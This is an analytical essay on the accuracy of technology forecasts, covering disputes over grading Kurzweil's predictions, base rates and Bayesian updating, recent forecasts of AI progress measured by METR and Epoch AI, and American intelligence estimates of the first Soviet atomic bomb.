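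Even the number of predictions depends on the grader. In an earlier count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same material and rated 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Armstrong found 172 predictions. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer graded this as two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil was credited with a correct prediction that only qualified the false one.

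Graders also disagree about how common a technology must be before a prediction about it counts as correct. Kurzweil gave himself credit for predicting displays that project images onto the eye, because some military units had them and he had not said they would be widespread. Luu rejected a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses, because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and one of his examples was a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

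When a prediction joined several claims with "and", Luu marked it false unless every claim was true. Kurzweil predicted computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He called this essentially correct, but Luu marked it false because only the book-sized ones were in use. Long predictions do badly under this rule. A prediction with four independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, has only a 24 percent chance of being right in full. The rule can also hide a real success. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, which was far from obvious in 1999, but Luu marked the prediction false because genetic algorithms were not.

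A forecast's accuracy also depends on how late it can come true and still count as correct. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and in 2010 he called this nearly right because IBM was building one for 2012. Mullins's rule would also allow a ten-year forecast to be three years late. Kurzweil goes further about his bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He says that if this happens in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his vision of the future will have been essentially correct.

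How grades are combined can also change the result. Of all the grades that the volunteers gave in 2020, 12 percent were "true". When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages (3 percent) rounded to "true". Luu takes this as a sign that the 12 percent was inflated, but averaging itself makes extreme results rarer, because an average can be close to "true" only if almost all the graders agree. It also reduced the share of clear failures, from 52 percent of the grades to 30 percent of the predictions (32 of 105).

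Kurzweil's 86 percent is not a credible measure of how accurate his predictions were as an ordinary reader would have understood them in 1999. He had an interest in the result and resolved nearly every ambiguity in his own favor. Luu's 7 percent is too low for most purposes, because Luu read the predictions strictly and did not look up some of them, since the rest of the record was already so poor. The volunteers' 30 to 42 percent for 2009 is probably the most useful figure, although the higher number comes from only nine people, most of whom graded only some of the predictions.

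The same dispute extends to other futurists. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, hired the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, Karnofsky (2022) concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the total instead of counting them as failures. With 40 hits, 30 near misses and 30 clear failures, a forecaster would score 57 percent by Karnofsky's method and 40 percent by Luu's.

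Luu also complains that Arb gave credit for statements that were not really predictions, including a passage by Asimov that consists mostly of questions about computers in sport. Arb's graders could also be too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the first person went into space in 1961. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb marked this prediction wrong, apparently because the grader took Heinlein to mean space travel for the masses.

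### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser later reviewed the record of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Experts in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources Mullins found gave figures only for other years.

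Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50 percent sure and badly if they claimed 90 percent. Kott and Perconti made this problem worse by turning hedged statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain assertions so that they would be easier to grade. Their study therefore cannot show whether the forecasters knew which of their claims were doubtful.

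The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline, the score that someone without special insight would have got on the same questions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large studies of political forecasting, avoided this problem by giving people a fixed set of answers. If a party can lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it, a random guess is right a third of the time. Nobody knows how often a random guess would be right for a forecast like "human hibernation by 2000". Tetlock's studies also provide little evidence about long-range forecasts, because most of the "long-term" results he published in 2005 covered only three to five years.

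Without a baseline, forecasters can raise their scores by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu attributes this to Caplan's habit of betting against other people's rash claims, and notes that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Most of Kurzweil's correct predictions on Luu's list were similarly safe. They included predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999, would be in wide use by 2019.

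A forecaster can also make several predictions that depend largely on the same trend. Predictions of faster chips in laptops, supercomputers and telephones, for example, will tend to succeed or fail together. Kurzweil's 147 predictions therefore amount to far fewer than 147 independent tests of his judgment.

Fame also biases the sample. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, who can become well known by being interesting rather than right. None of the futurists did well. To find accurate forecasters for comparison, Luu had to pick some from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge and the Microsoft executives of the 1990s. Luu noticed that they knew their subjects in much more depth than the futurists did. That knowledge may explain their accuracy, but Luu chose them knowing they had been right and did not look for equally knowledgeable people who had been wrong.

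None of these studies measures how often forecasters missed something important. Kott and Perconti admit that they graded only the technologies people predicted, not those that arrived without warning. They consider missing a technology as serious an error as predicting one wrongly, because an enemy may have it first. The physicists who dismissed a uranium bomb in early 1939 made this kind of error, which a list of failed predictions would omit.

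The record is thinnest for true breakthroughs, because most of the gradable forecasts concern things that already existed in some form and were getting better, cheaper or more common. *The Year 2000* included some real novelties, such as hibernation, and several of them are among its worst failures. The only broad comparison, *Futurism's Track Record*, is informal. It reports an impression, formed by reading many old predictions and histories of invention, that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become possible. Futurists judged feasibility far better, but they were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict long-term social effects. If this is right, a forecaster's good record on feasibility is little reason to trust their claims about timing or effects.

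### From a track record to a probability

A forecaster's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a claim about something new will come true, because most of the past claims may have extended familiar trends. Suppose that 80 of a forecaster's last 100 claims extended familiar trends, and 90 percent of those (72) came true. The other 20 announced something new, and 20 percent of those (4) came true. The forecaster was right 76 percent of the time overall, but if the next claim announces something new, the record suggests a 20 percent chance that it will come true.

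A better starting point is the base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind turned out true in the past. The question is then how much the forecaster's statement should change it. That depends on how much more likely the forecaster would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Bayes's rule puts the two together:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

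Suppose the base rate is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the forecaster is three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent.

Suppose that of 100 proposed technologies, 20 will arrive on time and 80 will not. A forecaster announces 60 percent of the first group, which is 12, and 20 percent of the second, which is 16. Only 12 of the 28 announcements, or 43 percent, are right. The forecaster has real skill, but most of the announcements are still wrong because so many more technologies fail to arrive on time than succeed.

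The forecaster would look much better with the same skill and an easier set of questions. If half of the proposed technologies were going to arrive, 75 percent of the announcements would be right, compared with about 6 percent if only 2 percent of the technologies were going to arrive. The gap between information technology and physical technology in the scoring studies could therefore arise even if forecasters understood both equally well.

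A forecaster's success rate alone doesn't show how much likelier they were to list an idea that would succeed than one that would fail. That also depends on how many comparable ideas succeeded. Albright found that about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's items came true. If 20 percent of comparable ideas in 1967 would succeed, Kahn and Wiener were about 3.3 times likelier to list a success than a failure. If 40 percent would succeed, they were only about 1.2 times likelier, and their list was of very little use. Nobody knows which percentage is closer, because nobody kept a list of the ideas they left out.

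The forecaster's motives also affect the calculation. If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not one was coming, its announcement leaves the probability at 20 percent. A second, equally skilled forecaster who reached the same conclusion independently would raise the probability from 43 percent to 69 percent, but one who merely repeated the first forecast would leave it unchanged.

The increase in probability from 20 to 43 percent changes whether a precaution is worth taking only if the precaution costs between 20 and 43 percent of the loss it would prevent.

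## How forecasts of AI compare with what happened

People forecast AI by asking experts, extending a measured trend, or writing a detailed story of the next few years. Some forecasts of each kind have come due and can be checked, but mostly those about how well AI does on tests. Forecasts of AI's economic effects are much harder to check, and nobody can yet check the ones about military power.

### Expert judgment

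In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had some grounds for confidence, because in the 1950s he had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, which most people find hard. But success at one kind of mental work turned out to be a poor guide to success at others. In 1985 machines still could not hold a conversation or reliably recognize a cup on a cluttered table, though most people do both with ease.

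Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from 1950. They reported in 2012 that more than a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They could not tell experts' predictions apart from those of amateurs, or from predictions that had already failed. If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both expect a technology in about twenty years, the evidence from the fifty years in between cannot have influenced their estimates much.

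Later researchers questioned many more people and asked them for probabilities. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The main result, cited by Rendall and colleagues, was a 50 percent chance by 2047 that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. When Grace's team asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50 percent date for machines being able to take over all of them was 2116. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so consistent respondents would have given similar dates. Neither date is very reliable, because the answers to two versions of nearly the same question were 69 years apart.

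Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve forecasts by having participants debate one another and scoring them afterward. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 169 people took part in several rounds of discussion over four months. Eighty were experts in relevant fields, and 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

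The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared some earlier forecasts by superforecasters and experts with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. On three other tests, covering competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension, experts had given the scores AI reached a 21 to 44 percent chance, and superforecasters 7 to 20 percent.

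A single surprise of this kind is weak evidence, because an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all of these questions, but they also expected too little progress.

The Institute's later panel of experts made a similar mistake about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved one of these problems. If the chance is the same each year, 60 percent over fifteen years is about 6 percent a year. The panel was right to think the event likely but would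 have been surprised to see it so soon.

In April and May 2026, the panel also answered an unusually exact question about AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

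Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated when. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability and the year 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a probability of about 80 percent and the year 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century that AGI exists. Halving the remaining 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they treat the medians as one person's opinion. The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the date from the 2023 survey only by coincidence, since the two groups were dating different milestones.

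### Trends in test scores

Anyone extending a trend needs a quantity that can keep growing, and most tests of AI are unsuitable because scores stop at 100 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, give AI agents the same ones, and fit a curve to each agent's results. The curve has roughly this form:

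chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, β is how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of three-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is three hours. Horizons are measured in the human expert's time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

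Between 2019 and 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that growth had sped up and forecast 24 hours. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's next model, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. But the 95 percent confidence interval for METR's new estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have been hardly better than Opus 4.5.

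The Institute's panelists were also too cautious. They expected the 80 percent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about 3.4 or 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The panel's forecast implies a doubling every seven months, close to the long-run rate. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, the rate given in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), they would have forecast more than six hours.

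By then METR was calling any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it had so few very long tasks. Nobody could therefore have graded Cotra's 24-hour forecast properly with the same tasks. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

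The research group Epoch AI deals with the ceiling on test scores by putting many tests on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assigns each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after all models have mastered the old test. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model with twice the points is not twice as capable, but it makes sense to say that models are gaining points twice as fast as before. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Brief* of November 11.

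Another measure, pretraining loss, showed a much sharper break that month. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in nine months than in the previous three years.

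The break may reflect a backlog of research at OpenAI rather than a sevenfold speedup in AI research itself. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together, which gives a fall of about 0.05 a year since 2022, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

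Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on this second stage, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve for comparison.

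METR's index and the ECI show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the measures diverge because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone tests this, forecasters have to choose between measures that imply very different rates of progress.

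### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue at the same rate. That assumption would fail if AI were doing a growing share of AI research, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for this effect. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

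*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which covers unreleased models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

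If AI has doubled the pace at which models become more capable, it must have sped up research on training methods by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods, and that AI mainly speeds up improvements in the methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth in capability, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If methods supply two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

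Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of discovery = √(labor × computing)

If labor has a weight of 50 percent in the formula and computing stays fixed, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models, which is close to her estimate. But the result is sensitive to the formula's assumptions. With a weight of 70 percent for labor, the same speed-up would need only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much of it.

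Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research are still scarce. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours making a training program run faster with the help of a randomly assigned Claude model, either newer or older. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares two AI models on a single task, so it cannot confirm or refute a tenfold gain over working without AI.

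In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist, writing on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), offered a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. METR found that the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. This fits nostalgebraist's account, though METR had other explanations, such as Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks.

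METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its view of the cause deserves more weight. The two explanations also imply different outcomes for 2027. If the gain was a one-time event, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady pace. If AI is driving the progress, the pace should rise again, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

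### Why test scores say less about effects

A capability trend is direct evidence for claims about when AI will reach a given capability, because it measures the same thing the claims are about. Claims about AI's effects require further assumptions about how well the tests represent real work and how people will use the technology. METR says that an eight-hour horizon on its own measure does not mean AI can do a professional's working day, because the human completion times come from people new to the project, the tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can score the answers. When METR graded whole pieces of work instead of running automatic checks, the agents did substantially worse.

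Tests in late 2026 show the same gap. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

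Measuring how AI affects a business is harder than running a test. In METR's study of how AI affects software developers' productivity, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and METR (2026) thinks its estimate of the benefit is probably too low.

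AI companies' revenue is easier to measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers find the products worth paying for, but revenue does not measure how much their own output has risen. Part of the apparent acceleration also comes from the faster-growing company making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 80 percent of the revenue and one growing tenfold has the rest, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up.

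### Scenarios and dated predictions

Scenario writers have to say what happens, in what order and when, which gives graders many claims to check but makes the whole story unlikely to come true exactly. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company that automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Most of its writers personally expected these events somewhat later than 2027.

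In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the more qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantities it had forecast were growing at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive about a year later than the scenario's date of March 2027.

By November 2026, two commentators had reached opposite verdicts on the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with OpenAI and Google figures on the tasks AI completes inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

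Most of Naam's discrepancy arises because models do much worse on the companies' messy internal work than on METR's tidy tasks. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's test would be 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. On that test, the scenario was therefore only about three times too high, which puts it six or seven months ahead of reality at one doubling every four months. Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right, since Mowshowitz is grading the speed of research and Naam is grading the length of the jobs that AI can finish.

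A forecaster can also give dates without telling a story. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made several dated predictions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025). Most were due within four months.

| Brundage's prediction | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics | End of 2025 | Wrong |
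| AI systems are significantly more autonomous and more people notice their economic effects | End of 2025 | Mostly right |
| Biological attacks are dramatically easier to carry out | End of 2025 | Too vague to grade |
| AI has transformed cybersecurity | End of 2025 | Too vague to grade |
| Computers do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

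The prediction about coding and mathematics was wrong. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's test still failed about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer five hours. In mathematics, AI had matched the best school students, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis until eleven months after the deadline. The prediction about autonomy was more accurate. METR's 50 percent horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had roughly doubled since GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August, and AI companies' revenue was growing quickly. Brundage named no measure or threshold for biology and cybersecurity, so graders could not settle whether those predictions came true.

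The prediction for the end of 2027 is a good example of a checkable forecast because it sets a date and a standard for both quality and cost. Brundage also avoids arguing about the meaning of AGI by describing the tasks instead. People could still disagree about whether the forecast came true. It applies only if nobody makes significant efforts to prevent the outcome, so a serious slowdown would leave it untested. "Almost every" task could also mean 90 percent or 99 percent. The Institute's definition of AGI settles such questions in advance by specifying 90 percent of tasks and a maximum cost.

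Experts disagree with Brundage by a wide margin. The Institute's panel gave only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, under a definition that lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. A year before Brundage's deadline, the best models did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. This is evidence against his date, but his forecast doesn't require them to meet the standard yet, and at the current pace they could improve a lot in a year.

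### Where forecasters expected too much and too little

In the 1960s, leading AI researchers expected far too much of AI. Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as contest mathematics and well-specified programming, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. But people who expected very fast progress have been too early in predicting that AI would do ordinary professional work, where success is a matter of judgment.

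The way companies train models probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can check a proof or run code thousands of times a day, but it may take months to learn whether a research project was worth starting. The superforecasters' larger errors may have a separate cause. They tend to start from base rates and expect slow change, which works well on most questions but badly when a trend is steep.

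Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would contribute to AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognize this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, these low estimates were better than they now look.

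The recent misses probably make forecasters look more cautious about AI in general than they were. Only forecasts about questions with clear answers can be graded quickly, and AI has improved fastest on those questions. A forecaster who responded by making every predicted date earlier would correct the dates for mathematics but could make the dates for ordinary work less accurate.

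## How secrecy distorts estimates of a rival's progress

After August 1945, Americans forecasting the Soviet atomic bomb had an easier job than anyone forecasting AI. They knew a bomb was feasible, had built two kinds themselves, and had only one serious rival to watch. Yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, earlier than nearly all American estimates and more than a decade earlier than some.

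Most of the estimates in the table come from the historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The CIA historian Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces how the agency's dates changed and gives the British date.

| Forecaster | Made | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | About 10 years | 6 years late |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years late |
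| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | Nearly 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | About 2 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Months to 4 years late |
| Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | Too vague to grade |
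| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 | At least 2 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | 16 months late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years late |

The estimates did not improve as the first Soviet atomic test approached. Szilard's estimate of six years was about one and a half times the actual wait. In July 1948, the CIA's most probable date was five years away, but the test took place 14 months later. Steury remarks that the CIA's projections became "more precise but less accurate" as it analyzed the question further.

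### Uranium and calcium

Groves ran a trust that had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Known deposits were a poor guide to the total supply, because before the war people used uranium mainly as a yellow pigment and had hardly looked for it. When governments began prospecting, they found it was fairly plentiful. The trust's holdings were a closely guarded secret, so few people could question what Groves concluded from them.

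The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake using prewar geological surveys. The West had ore that was at least half uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet program, but the analysts trusted their figure for Soviet reserves so much that they used it to dismiss better evidence.

That evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 the CIA learned that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year, so Bitterfeld's output was roughly 70 to 120 times as large. Calcium this pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody needed so much for anything else. Later that year a source at the plant produced shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow.

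The analysts calculated that this calcium was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium the CIA thought it had, about 2,700 tons, in less than four years. Either the Soviets were making far more calcium than they could use or they had more uranium than the surveys showed. The analysts trusted the surveys. They should have given the calcium figure more weight, because it was a recent measurement of the program's activity and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported it.

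American analysts also misjudged how far the Soviets had got. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a small reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The United States had taken another 31 months to reach the Trinity test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the CIA called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test gives early August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The match must be partly luck, but it suggests that Steury is too hard on the analysts for using American experience as their timetable. The timetable was good for this last stage, but the analysts counted from a date six months too late.

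A year later, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. The agency raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but still thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first one. If lack of uranium was holding the program back, more uranium should have made that date earlier. The CIA also reported that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress, though this may have reflected Stalin's impatience more than the state of the program.

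### Spies, rival agencies and Stalin

The Soviet Union had several agents inside the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. According to Gordin, none of the American forecasters explicitly allowed for the spying. Groves, who knew more about it than the others, apparently did not consider it either. The CIA maintained until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it. Its analysts thought the lack of good ore canceled out any help from spies or captured German scientists, so their mistake about uranium made them complacent about everything else. Soviet officials hinted in 1947 that they already had the secret of the bomb, but the Americans had no reason to trust them.

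American knowledge was also scattered. *Regression*, a historical study of the program's decline, describes how the government disbanded Groves's intelligence team after the war and spread its work over many agencies. A CIA office was supposed to combine their information, but none of the about 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

CIA analysts were still forecasting the first Soviet bomb weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) describes how an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris in early September. Government scientists spent the next weeks analyzing samples. On September 20, the CIA's analysts produced a paper repeating their estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. Truman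 announced the test three days later.

Some estimates also suited the people making them. Gordin reports that the Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which perhaps feared becoming obsolete, expected a long wait. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits the Air Force alone with getting the date right. This is weak evidence that the Air Force knew more, since it had a reason to predict an early bomb whatever it knew. The Air Force was also inconsistent, since its intelligence staff agreed in July 1948 that mid-1953 was the most probable date, according to the CIA's memorandum to Truman.

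Groves mainly doubted that the Soviet Union could give its scientists the industrial support they needed, as War on the Rocks explains. Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. Groves had identified the real obstacles, but he was judging what a ruined economy could support under an ordinary government. Stalin took factories from Central and Eastern Europe, sent prospectors across Central Asia, and let an already impoverished population go without. A forecast based on a rival's resources also depends on how much its leaders will sacrifice, which the Americans badly misjudged.

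### What "five years" meant

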